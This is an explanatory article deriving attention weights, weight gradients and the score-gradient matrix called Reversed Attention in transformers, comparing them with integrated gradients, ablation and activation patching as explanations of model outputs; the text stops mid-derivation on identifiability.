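# Gradients through transformer attention, and whether they or the attention weights explain a model

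## Attention, gradients and what an explanation has to do

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence using attention, a step in which the vector at each position draws on the vectors at other positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most language models since then have followed it. For every pair of positions, attention produces a weight between 0 and 1, the share that one position takes from the other. People have long read these weights as showing what the model relied on. Training also computes the derivative of the model's error with respect to each weight, which is the rate at which the error would change if that weight changed. Whether the weights or the derivatives explain an output depends on what they measure and on what an explanation has to do.

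### How attention works

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward network that works on every position separately, and each part adds its output to the vector it received. The running sum at a position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix turns this sum into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns it as the next token.

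Inside the attention part, the model multiplies the vector at position i by three learned matrices and obtains a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The query at i and the key at j settle how much i draws from j. The value at j is what it draws:

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_l exp(s_il)

o_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and d is the number of entries in a query or key. The dot product is divided by √d because dot products of long vectors grow large. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d. They suspected that large dot products push the next step into a region where its derivatives are tiny.

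The next step is the softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in its row, so that the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the output o_i is then 0.67 v_1 + 0.24 v_2 + 0.09 v_3. If the first score rises to 3, the weights become about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the second and third tokens lose weight even though their scores have not changed.

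The attention score s_ij is the value before the softmax, and the attention weight a_ij is the value after it. The matrix A holds the weights, with a_ij in row i and column j. Usage varies in the literature, and *Reversed Attention* (Katz and Wolf, 2024) uses "attention scores" for the entries of A.

A model that generates text from left to right must not attend to later positions, so its causal mask sets s_ij to −∞ wherever j comes after i. Because the exponential of −∞ is 0, every entry of A above the diagonal is 0. Models such as BERT, which process a whole text at once to classify it, have no causal mask.

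Each layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own query, key and value matrices. The original transformer had vectors of 512 entries and eight heads per layer, each with queries and keys of 64 entries. An output matrix maps the heads' combined results back to full width, and the layer adds the output to the residual stream. The three formulas hold within a single head, so a model produces one matrix A per head for each prompt. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 1,200 heads.

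### Differentiating a model

The derivative ∂y/∂x is the rate at which y changes when x changes by a very small amount and the other inputs stay fixed. If it equals 3, raising x by 0.01 raises y by about 0.03. The chain rule extends this to computations with several steps. If x determines h and h determines y, then ∂y/∂x = ∂y/∂h · ∂h/∂x. If x affects y through several routes, ∂y/∂x is the sum of the products for each route.

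A forward pass runs the model from tokens to output and keeps the intermediate values. The backward pass works from the output towards the input, multiplying by the derivative of each step. For a step z = xW, where W is a matrix of learned parameters, it multiplies the derivative with respect to z by the transpose of W to get the derivative with respect to x. Katz and Wolf describe the vector passed back as an error signal. One backward pass gives the derivative of y with respect to every parameter and every intermediate value, including attention.

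All of this requires y to be a single number, called the target. In training, the target is a loss, which measures how far the output is from the desired one, and each parameter is moved slightly in the direction opposite to its derivative. To explain an output, people often use a logit instead, or the difference between two logits, such as "Rome" minus "Paris", which cancels any effect that raises both equally. A positive derivative means that slightly increasing a value raises the target. This makes the desired answer less likely if the target is the loss, but raises the answer's logit if that logit is the target.

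Two of these derivatives concern attention. The weight gradient G, with entries G_ij = ∂y/∂a_ij, measures how the output y changes when one attention weight changes and the others stay fixed. This can't happen in a real forward pass, because the softmax makes each row of weights sum to 1. Backpropagating one step further, through the softmax to the scores, gives the score gradient R, which Katz and Wolf named Reversed Attention.

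### Why attention weights look like an explanation

Attention weights have several advantages as explanations. The model already computes them, so obtaining them takes no extra computation. A row of A can be read as shares divided among the tokens, and each weight multiplies a token's value vector in the formula for o_i. Vaswani and colleagues remarked that attention "could yield more interpretable models", and showed heads whose patterns appeared to follow the structure of sentences. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, argue more cautiously that an explanation should preferably use mechanisms known to be central to the model, even though the weights do not directly determine its outputs.

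The formulas show how a position can have a large attention weight but little effect on the answer. If v_j is very short, or points in a direction that barely affects later layers, a weight of 0.9 on position j adds almost nothing. After the first layer, the residual stream at position j also contains information from other tokens, so a heat map that colours token j may be misattributing their contribution to it. The residual stream also carries each position's own vector past the head unchanged, and A does not include that route.

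None of this proves that attention weights mislead in any particular model, but it does mean that someone has to check. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) treat a heat map over the input as a claim about which parts mattered more to the decision. They are equally suspicious of any model reputed to be "inherently interpretable". By then, researchers were already disputing whether attention is explanation.

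### Faithfulness and plausibility

The check has to establish faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg define as how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their worst case, a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and the judge mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's actual reasons.

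Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility. Asking whether it helps them reveals little more about how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing and do better at their task, although the highlighted tokens had nothing to do with the model's decisions. Attention maps can mislead people in the same way, because a head that links a pronoun to its noun looks sensible whether or not the link influenced the output.

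Nobody can compare an explanation directly with the model's true reasoning, so tests of faithfulness have to use proxies, which can disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines, among others, two common criteria for an explanation that picks out a set of tokens. Sufficiency measures whether the model's probability for its answer holds up when only those tokens remain, while comprehensiveness measures whether the probability drops when they are removed. Suppose a film review contains both "superb" and "excellent", and either word alone is enough for the model to call it positive. An explanation that picks out only "superb" does perfectly on sufficiency but fails completely on comprehensiveness, because the model can still make the same prediction from "excellent".

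Shanklin and colleagues prove that such criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In their view, the word "faithful" doesn't specify which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response of the model counts in the explanation's favour, or how to combine the results. So one can hardly test the claim that "attention weights are faithful" until somebody specifies all three.

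Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation's faithfulness should be judged by degree, for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, rather than as a plain yes or no. They reason that an explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a determined critic will find inputs on which any given method fails.

### One prediction or the role of a component

People use attention to try to explain two different things. One is a single prediction, such as why the model answered "Rome" to a particular prompt. The answer is usually an attribution, which gives each token or component a number for its contribution to the output. The other is what a component does in general, for example that a certain head copies information from the preceding token. That claim covers many inputs, so one prompt can illustrate it but not establish it.

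The evidence for one does not carry over to the other. A head may attend to the preceding token on nearly every prompt and still have no influence on the answer to this one. A head may also decide this answer by way of a pattern that it shows almost nowhere else. Interventions inside the model, the subject of the last part of this section's tools, mostly serve to find the role of components: *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*

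(2024), a review of that field, gives this as their primary objective. Even then, the finding applies only to the kinds of prompt the researchers tried.

### Small changes and removals

A derivative describes the effect of a very small change around the current input. Removing something is a larger change, and the two can lead to opposite conclusions about what matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, yet setting x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. The reverse also happens. If an attention weight of 0.001 has a derivative of 5, the output is sensitive to that weight, but deleting it lowers the output by only about 0.005.

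**Gradient times input** converts a slope into a contribution with the least computation. It multiplies each input value by its derivative, x_i · ∂y/∂x_i, which estimates how much y would fall if x_i went to 0 and the slope stayed constant. The estimate is exact for a linear function. For y = x_1 x_2 at the point (1, 1), each input receives a contribution of 1. Each contribution is correct on its own, since setting either input to 0 lowers y by 1, but they add up to 2, while y is only 1. For attention weights instead of inputs, the product is A ⊙ G, called gradient-weighted attention, where ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry.

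**Integrated gradients**, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with flat stretches by averaging the slope along a path. The user picks a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of the input, such as a black image or an all-zero vector for a word. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the ReLU example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 1/2, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the change in output. In general, the attributions add up to the change in output, f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Calculating them takes 20 to 300 gradient computations, whereas gradient times input needs one.

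Completeness does not make an attribution unique. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) return to y = x_1 x_2 at (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input 1/2. From the baseline (1, 0), it gives x_1 nothing and x_2 the full 1, because only x_2 differs from the baseline. Both results are valid, but each explains the prediction relative to a different baseline, and a reader who sees only the heat map cannot tell which baseline was used.

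**Ablation** makes a large change directly instead of relying on gradients. The experimenter removes a token or overwrites a component's output, then runs the model again. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with the component's average over a dataset. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the mean slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation (an internal value of the network). Neither method isolates which information the component carried. If the model stops answering "Rome" to "The Colosseum is in", the lost component may have carried the landmark, but it may just as well have carried the fact that the text is in English.

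**Activation patching** replaces an activation with its value from another run of the same model. In a simple version described by Heimersheim and Nanda, the model first runs on "The Louvre is in" and its activations are saved. It then runs on "The Colosseum is in" with one activation replaced by its saved value, and the test measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both prompts are in English and ask for a place, so a shift suggests that the patched component handles the landmark. The procedure is also called causal mediation analysis, though *PatchLens* (2026) more precisely describes it as an application of that method to activations.

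The direction of a patch determines what it tests. The clean prompt shows the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the original was necessary to keep the behaviour. When a behaviour needs two components at once, denoising them one at a time misses both, because restoring one has no effect while the other is still corrupted. Noising finds both. When either component is enough on its own, noising one has no visible effect because the other still produces the behaviour, but denoising finds both.

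## Deriving the second attention matrix from the backward pass

Activation patching needs a new forward pass for each component it tests, whereas one backward pass gives a derivative for every attention score in the model. For a single head, let F be the target and let g_i = ∂F/∂o_i be its derivative with respect to the head's output at position i. Everything after the head (the output matrix, the later layers and the final logits) enters the calculation only through these vectors. To get g_i, the backward pass takes the derivative of F with respect to the attention layer's output at position i and multiplies it by the transpose of this head's part of the output matrix. It then works backward through the mixing of values, the softmax and the dot product, in that order.

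### From the output to the values and the weights

The head's output is o_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j, so F can change through the values or through the weights. The value v_j enters the output at every position i that attends to j, and each time the head scales it by a_ij. Adding up these routes gives

∂F/∂v_j = Σ_i a_ij g_i

The forward pass computes output i as a sum of the values weighted by row i of A. The backward pass uses column j of the same matrix to weight the error signals that are summed into the gradient for v_j, so a token that hardly any position attends to gets almost no value gradient from this head. Under a causal mask, only positions from j onwards contribute to this gradient.

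For the weights, raise a_ij by a small amount ε and hold everything else in the row fixed. The output o_i moves by ε v_j, and F changes by ε times the dot product of g_i and v_j. The weight gradient is therefore

G_ij = g_i · v_j

G_ij is large and positive when adding more of v_j to the head's output at position i would raise F sharply. The weight a_ij does not appear in the formula, so G_ij can be large even when a_ij is close to zero. It also has a value above the diagonal, where the causal mask sets a_ij to zero.

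Suppose F is a logit and a row has three tokens. Let the error signal be g = (2, −1) and the values be v_1 = (1, 0), v_2 = (2, 2) and v_3 = (0, 1). The dot products of g with the values are G = (2, 2, −1). More weight on either of the first two tokens would raise the logit, and more weight on the third would lower it.

### Through the softmax

Raising s_ij raises both the numerator of a_ij and the sum that divides the whole row, so it changes every weight in the row. The quotient rule gives

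∂a_ij/∂s_ij = a_ij (1 − a_ij)

∂a_ik/∂s_ij = −a_ij a_ik for k ≠ j

Together these derivatives form the softmax Jacobian, a square matrix for each row of attention. It equals diag(a) − aaᵀ, where a is the row of weights and diag(a) has those weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the weights are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the derivatives with respect to the first score are 0.25, −0.15 and −0.10. Raising that score by 0.01 raises the first weight by about 0.0025 and lowers the other two by the same total, in proportion to their size.

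The score gradient R_ij = ∂F/∂s_ij adds up the effects on F of all these changes:

R_ij = a_ij (1 − a_ij) G_ij − Σ_{k≠j} a_ij a_ik G_ik

Taking out the common factor a_ij leaves

R_ij = a_ij (G_ij − Σ_k a_ik G_ik)

The sum in the bracket is the row's average weight gradient, weighted by the attention weights. A token's score gradient is positive when its weight gradient is above this average and negative when it is below.

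In the example, the average is 0.5 · 2 + 0.3 · 2 + 0.2 · (−1) = 1.4.

| Token | Weight a | Weight gradient G | G minus the average | Score gradient R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −1 | −2.4 | −0.48 |

A direct calculation confirms the first entry. Raising the first score by 0.1 changes the weights to about (0.525, 0.285, 0.190). With the same three weight gradients, the logit rises by 2 · 0.025 − 2 · 0.015 + 0.010, or about 0.03, which is 0.1 times 0.30.

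The average also has a shorter form. Because G_ik = g_i · v_k, the sum Σ_k a_ik G_ik equals g_i · Σ_k a_ik v_k, which is g_i · o_i. The output in the example is (1.1, 0.8), and its dot product with (2, −1) is again 1.4. The score gradient is therefore also

R_ij = a_ij g_i · (v_j − o_i)

In this form, R compares each value with the head's current output. If a token's value equals that output, its score gradient is 0 however much attention it receives, because shifting weight towards it would not change the output.

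### From the scores to the queries and keys

The last formula to reverse is s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d. A small change in q_i alters every score in row i, and a small change in k_j alters every score in column j. The chain rule gives

∂F/∂q_i = (1/√d) Σ_j R_ij k_j

∂F/∂k_j = (1/√d) Σ_i R_ij q_i

So each query gradient is a combination of the keys, weighted by a row of R, and each key gradient is a combination of the queries, weighted by a column of R. If the three keys in the example are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the query gradient is (−0.18, −0.30)/√2, or about (−0.13, −0.21). The gradient of the query matrix combines each query gradient with the input vector at that position, and the gradient of the key matrix is computed the same way from the key gradients.

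Katz and Wolf include the factor 1/√d in R, so their values for a head with 64-entry queries are one eighth of those defined here. The signs and the comparison between heads of equal width stay the same.

Position encodings affect this last step but leave the formula for R alone. Many current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position before taking the dot product. If Θ_i is the rotation at position i, the score is (Θ_i q_i) · (Θ_j k_j) / √d. The derivation of R starts from the scores, however they came about, so it still holds. The query gradient changes to

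∂F/∂q_i = (1/√d) Σ_j R_ij Θ_iᵀ Θ_j k_j

which mixes keys after turning each one by the angle between the two positions. Katz and Wolf leave rotary encoding out of their mathematics but run their experiments on Llama 2 and GPT-J, which use it. The omission doesn't invalidate their R matrices. It does complicate the picture of a query moving towards a key, since in these models it moves towards a rotated copy of the key.

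Other models add a learned number to each score according to the distance between the two tokens. Each number affects every pair at its distance, so its gradient is the sum of R along a diagonal. *Fast and Exact Relative-Position Attention via Structure-Aware Kernels* (2026) describes a program that sums score gradients by distance during the backward pass. When several query heads share one set of keys and values, each head has its own R, and the key gradient is the sum of the contributions from all those heads.

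### Reversed Attention

The formula for R is older than the name Reversed Attention. Dao, Fu and colleagues derived it in *FlashAttention* (2022) to train transformers faster, and studies of how attention learns also use it. Earlier work treated R as an intermediate result, but Katz and Wolf studied R itself in a paper at the computational linguistics conference NAACL in April 2025. They drew it as a heat map beside the ordinary attention map and asked what it showed.

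They call R an attention matrix because the backward pass builds and uses it much as the forward pass builds and uses A. The forward pass takes the dot product of every query with every key, and the backward pass takes the dot product of every error signal with every value, which gives G. Both produce one number for each pair of tokens. The forward pass then applies the softmax to each row, while the backward pass subtracts the row's average from each entry and multiplies by a_ij. Because of this factor, the causal mask's zeros carry over, and R is lower triangular like A. The forward pass uses A to mix values, and the backward pass uses R to mix keys and queries.

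The algebra is correct, but the comparison is least exact for the row-by-row adjustment. Katz and Wolf describe both operations as normalisation, yet the softmax turns a row into shares of a whole, while the backward step centres the row on 0. Summing R_ij over j gives the average Σ_j a_ij G_ij minus itself, because the weights sum to 1, so every row of R sums to 0. The same result follows from the forward pass, because adding a constant to all the scores in a row leaves the softmax, and therefore F, unchanged.

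A row of R therefore contains both positive and negative entries unless it is all zeros. In the example, 0.30 and 0.18 balance −0.48, so the entries are not percentages of influence. Under a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, with a weight of 1, so its row of R is always 0.

A and R also differ in the size of their rows. Each row of A sums to 1, whether or not the head affects the answer. The entries of R scale with g_i, so R is all zeros for a head whose output has no influence on F. This is why Katz and Wolf can rank heads by the overall size of R. Rows of R can also differ in size within a head. If F is a logit at the final position, only the last row of R can be non-zero in the last layer, because that layer's output at earlier positions cannot affect F. In earlier layers, other rows can also be non-zero because later attention layers carry information from those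 positions to the final one.

The most important difference is that A depends only on the model and the prompt, while R also depends on a target. Katz and Wolf give GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, the prompt "Cherry tomato is a type of". In the head they examine, most of the forward attention goes to a newline at the start. With "tomato" as the target, R is largest in the row of the final "of" and the column of "tomato". With "cherry" as the target, the emphasis moves to the column of "Cherry", although the forward pass and A are unchanged. They picked this head because its R was among the largest in the model, so the example shows how to read a clear case but gives little idea of a typical head.

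R is linear in g_i, so doubling the target doubles R. If the target is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", R is the R for the first logit minus the R for the second. A heat map of R is incomplete without its target, just as a map of integrated gradients is incomplete without its baseline.

### The sign

The sign of R also depends on whether F is a logit or a loss. With a loss, gradient descent pushes scores down where R is positive and up where R is negative. Taking −F as the loss in the worked example changes R to (−0.30, −0.18, 0.48). Descent then pushes the first two scores up and the third down, which is the direction that raises the logit.

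Katz and Wolf differentiate a loss, so the negative entries in their maps mark the connections that training would strengthen. In the caption to their drawing of a query and a key, they write that the two move towards each other when their entry of R is negative. In an appendix, they test GPT-2 XL on "I like Italy and France. I visited the city of" with "Paris" as the target. In the head they show, the last row of R is positive at "Italy" and negative at "France", and they conclude that descent brings the last token's query closer to the key of "France", which agrees with the derivation. Their description of the same test with "Rome" as the target doesn't help confirm the derivation, because it assigns the entries to "Paris" and "Rome", and neither word is in the prompt.

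A negative entry R_ij on its own raises the score between q_i and k_j during gradient descent. This follows from the paper's update rule. For a matrix that turns an input x into an output z, one token's contribution to a descent step changes z by −η‖x‖² ∂F/∂z, where η is the learning rate and ‖x‖² is the squared length of x. For the query matrix, z is q_i, and ∂F/∂q_i contains the term R_ij k_j / √d. A positive R_ij therefore moves q_i away from k_j, and a negative one moves it towards k_j. The same holds for the movement of k_j relative to q_i. A sentence in the main text appears to claim the opposite, that positive entries of R shift the model's parameters towards the queries and keys that produced them because descent uses a negative learning rate.

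Training changes the query and key matrices and cannot set each score freely, so a whole row can behave differently from its separate entries. With the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), a descent step on −F moves the query in the direction (−0.13, −0.21). All three scores then fall, in the proportions 3 : 5 : 8. Since the third falls furthest, the first weight rises and the third weight drops, and the logit rises as intended. The second weight drops slightly, even though its entry of R favours it, because its key overlaps with the third token's key and the step lowers both scores. R gives the best direction for scores that could move independently. Predicting how training will change them also requires the queries, the keys, the inputs and the other tokens that share the same matrices.

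### Computing R in practice

Every training run computes R, but modern software doesn't keep it. For a sequence of n tokens, A, G and R each have n² entries per head. For one 1,024-token prompt, the R matrices of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads contain about 1.26 billion numbers. The standard backward pass that Dao and colleagues describe writes the full G and R to the GPU's main memory and reads them back for the next step. Moving these numbers takes much longer than the arithmetic.

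FlashAttention avoids storing them. It is a fused kernel, a single GPU program that carries out several steps without writing the intermediate results to main memory. The forward pass saves the outputs o_i and the statistics needed to normalise each row's softmax. The backward pass then processes the matrix in blocks small enough for the chip's fast memory. For each block, it recomputes the scores from the queries and keys, uses the saved statistics to turn them into attention weights, and computes the block of G from the error signals and values. It then forms the block of R, adds that block's contribution to the query and key gradients, and discards the block.

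The identity Σ_k a_ik G_ik = g_i · o_i makes it possible to compute the gradient block by block. A block contains only part of a row, which is not enough to compute the row's average, but the dot product g_i · o_i gives that average from two short vectors. On GPT-2 medium with 1,024 tokens, Dao and colleagues measured 7.3 milliseconds for the forward and backward passes of attention together, against 41.7 with the standard method. The new method did more arithmetic, 75.2 billion operations instead of 66.6 billion, but moved 4.4 gigabytes through main memory instead of 40.3. Its results are exact up to rounding.

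Later kernels use the same method. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) adapts it to four-bit numbers on recent Nvidia chips, and its backward pass reconstructs the attention weights from the low-precision values that the forward pass saved. Such a kernel therefore computes R from rounded weights.

To inspect R, you have to calculate it outside the fused kernel. One way is to use a plain implementation of attention that keeps the scores, and have automatic differentiation return the derivative with respect to them. *Scaling Bidirectional Spans and Span Violations in Attention Mechanism* (2025) does this in PyTorch by detaching the scores from the rest of the calculation, recomputing the head's output from them and passing the error signal back through that step alone. Training with the rebuilt gradients should have matched ordinary training exactly, but the best validation results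 were 5.5089 and 5.5167. The paper attributes the gap to numerical error.

A researcher can also leave the fast kernel in place, record the queries, keys, values and error signals of one head, and calculate A, G and R from the formula afterwards. Calculating a single row, such as the final token's, requires only one query, one error signal, and the keys and values, so the full matrix is unnecessary. Each row of R must sum to 0, so adding up a row is a quick check for mistakes in either method, though it will not catch a wrong sign.

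The backward pass through attention takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. In *LazyFlash*, Deng, Fan and Li (2026) count four large matrix products in the backward pass and two in the forward pass. All four depend on the error signals, so a position with a small g_i contributes little to any gradient. They found the error signals very unevenly spread over the sequence, particularly in fine-tuning where the loss covers only part of the text. Their method usually skips blocks of positions with small error signals, and enlarges the contribution of those it keeps so that the gradient stays correct on average. Fine-tuning the language model Qwen3-8B this way cut the time for the attention backward pass from 1,430 to 507 milliseconds per batch. The model scored 30.24 on a test of long texts, against 29.64 with the full calculation. Most rows of R can therefore be close to empty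 without harm to training, and in such fine-tuning a researcher can expect to find most of R's content in the rows with large error signals.

Some methods differentiate the backward pass itself to find how the gradients, including R, would change if the inputs changed. Certain optimisers do this to estimate the curvature of the loss. Methods that train a model to learn well from later updates also do it, because they differentiate through those updates. A training objective that penalised large entries of R would require it too. *FlashBoB* (Givans, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) points out that PyTorch's fast attention programs do not support this calculation, so the software has to fall back on the plain version, which stores the large matrices.

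In September 2026 they published a kernel that calculates this second derivative exactly in blocks. The result for the scores has the same form as R, an attention weight multiplied by the difference between an entry and its row's weighted average, but with a more complicated entry in place of G_ij. With two extra numbers per row, the kernel avoids storing any n × n matrix. For an isolated attention layer the size of GPT-2 small's, on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, plain PyTorch ran out of memory at 8,192 tokens, while the new kernel reached 262,144. Complete models gain less because their other parts also need memory. At 32,768 tokens, the isolated kernel used about 6.6 gigabytes, while a full second-order training step of GPT-2 small used about 125 gigabytes.

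## How the score gradient depends on the attention weights

The attention weight a_ij appears twice in the formula R_ij = a_ij (G_ij − Σ_k a_ik G_ik), once in front of the bracket and once inside the average. Because the average includes token j, a token with a weight of 0.99 is compared almost entirely with itself. Taking token j out of the average makes the weight's effect clearer.

### The weight and the gap

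Let M_ij be the average weight gradient of the other tokens in the row, with their attention weights rescaled to sum to 1:

M_ij = Σ_{k≠j} a_ik G_ik / (1 − a_ij)

The average over the whole row is then a_ij G_ij + (1 − a_ij) M_ij. Substituting this into the formula for R gives

R_ij = a_ij (1 − a_ij) (G_ij − M_ij)

The product a_ij (1 − a_ij) depends only on token j's attention weight. The last factor is the gap between what more weight on token j would do to the target and what more weight on the other tokens would do. For the three-token row of the previous section, the formula gives the same values of R as before:

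| Token | a | a(1 − a) | G | M | Gap | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 2 | 1.14 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.16 | −1 | 2.00 | −3.00 | −0.48 |

The gap can't exceed the difference between the largest and smallest weight gradients in the row, so a tiny weight makes R tiny unless that difference is enormous. With a weight of 0.001 and a gap of 3, R is about 0.003. A large weight can still give a small R, because the gap may be close to 0 and because the factor 1 − a_ij shrinks as the weight approaches 1 (saturation, covered in the next section). At a fixed gap, R peaks at a weight of 0.5 and is the same at 0.9 as at 0.1.

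If the rest of the model is linear, the gap stays fixed when only the score s_ij changes. Raising s_ij shrinks the other weights in proportion, so M_ij, the average computed with those weights, doesn't change. The target is then a linear function of a_ij, and a_ij follows an S-shaped curve as s_ij rises. R is the slope of that curve at the current score, and it is largest when a_ij = 1/2.

Other researchers have derived the same score gradient and interpreted it through reinforcement learning, where the advantage of an action is how much better it is than the average action. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, call the difference between G_ij and the row's average an advantage, with the sign flipped because they differentiate a loss. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) proves that the score gradient has the form of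 a policy-gradient update, which makes actions with above-average rewards more likely. The paper describes this update as variance-reduced. In reinforcement learning, subtracting the average reduces the noise from sampling one action at a time, but an attention head mixes all the tokens at once without sampling, so it has no such noise to reduce.

The advantage equals the gap multiplied by 1 − a_ij, so a token with 99% of the attention has an advantage of only 1% of its gap.

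Agarwal and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in training. If a value helps a query, the score between them rises. The larger attention weight then increases that query's influence on the value's updates, which makes the value more useful to the query. The factor 1 − a_ij slows the rise in the score as the weight approaches 1, but the value's gradient has no such factor. This fits their observation that attention often settles early in training while the values continue to change.

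### Predicting the effect of removing a token

If F depends linearly on the head's output o_i, the weight and score gradients also give the exact effect of removing a token. The two identities below follow from that assumption by algebra.

Suppose first that someone sets a_ij to 0 and leaves the other weights alone. The output loses a_ij v_j, so the target falls by a_ij g_i · v_j:

drop when the weight is zeroed = a_ij G_ij

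This is the corresponding entry of gradient-weighted attention, A ⊙ G. The remaining weights no longer sum to 1.

Now suppose that someone masks the token by setting s_ij to −∞. The softmax divides the other weights by 1 − a_ij so that they sum to 1 again. The head's contribution to the target changes from a_ij G_ij + (1 − a_ij) M_ij to M_ij, and the difference is a_ij times the gap:

drop when the token is masked = a_ij (G_ij − M_ij) = R_ij / (1 − a_ij)

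| Token | Attention weight | Drop when zeroed (A ⊙ G) | R | Drop when masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.48 | −0.60 |

A direct calculation for token 3 agrees. Masking it leaves weights of 0.625 and 0.375 on the first two tokens, so the output becomes (1.375, 0.75). Its dot product with g = (2, −1) rises from 1.4 to 2.0.

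Masking tokens 1, 2 and 3 therefore changes the logit by −0.6, −0.26 and +0.6. Attention ranks token 3 last, although masking it moves the logit as far as masking token 1. A ⊙ G also ranks it last by size. R ranks it first, overstating its effect relative to tokens with larger weights, because R leaves out the division by 1 − a_ij. For example, in a row of two tokens with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and weight gradients of 1 and 0, R has the same size for both tokens, at 0.09 and −0.09. But masking the first would lower the target by 0.9, while masking the second would raise it by only 0.1.

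Dividing R by a_ij instead gives G_ij minus the row's average. This difference is how much the target would rise if the head gave token j all of its attention, and it is 0.6 for both token 1 and token 2.

Zeroing a weight and masking a token are both reasonable experiments. Zeroing measures what the token's value adds to the sum, while masking measures how the result would change if the head excluded the token and spread its attention over the others. Only masking leaves a set of weights that a softmax can produce.

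Adding the same vector c to every value changes A ⊙ G but not R. It adds g_i · c to every G_ij in row i, so the gaps stay the same, while each entry of A ⊙ G changes by a_ij g_i · c. With c = (1, 0) in the example, A ⊙ G goes from (1.0, 0.6, −0.2) to (2.0, 1.2, 0.2), so token 3 now appears to raise the logit instead of lowering it. BERT adds a learned bias of this kind to every value. Each row of weights sums to 1, so the bias reaches the output in full whichever tokens the head attends to, but A ⊙ G divides its effect among the tokens in proportion to their attention weights.

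In a real model, F is not linear in o_i, because the feed-forward networks, later attention layers and normalisation steps are nonlinear. Both identities are therefore approximations, usually worse for larger removals. They also apply to only one row of one head, whereas deleting a word from the prompt affects every head that attends to it.

### Different weights with the same output

Some changes to A have no effect on the head's output at all. Add a fourth token with the value (1, 1) to the example, and compare these two rows of weights:

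(0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0)

(0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3)

Both rows of attention weights produce the output (1.1, 0.8), because the fourth token's value is the average of the other three. Taking 0.3 from the fourth token and giving 0.1 to each of the others therefore doesn't change the output or anything computed from it. A heat map would leave the fourth token blank for the first row but show it with the second-largest weight for the second.

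Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, showed that such alternatives exist whenever the sequence is long enough. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. A row has n weights, but the output of a head of width d has only d numbers. The weights can therefore change in at least n − d independent directions without changing the output, or at least n − d − 1 if the row must still sum to 1. Because the softmax makes every unmasked token's weight positive, a small enough step in any of these directions also keeps the weights non-negative. BERT's heads have a width of 64, so a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 directions. With a causal mask, n counts only the tokens a row can attend to, so the argument does not apply to early rows.

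The model still computes exactly one A for a given set of parameters and a prompt, so its attention is not ambiguous. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) therefore uses a stricter definition, which counts alternative weights only if the head could itself compute them. The result of Brunner and colleagues means that some of the pattern in a heat map may not reach the rest of the model, and so may have no effect on the output.

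The weight gradient ignores all such changes. Let δ_ij be a change to row i that leaves the output alone, so that Σ_j δ_ij v_j = 0. Because G_ij = g_i · v_j,

Σ_j δ_ij G_ij = g_i · Σ_j δ_ij v_j = 0

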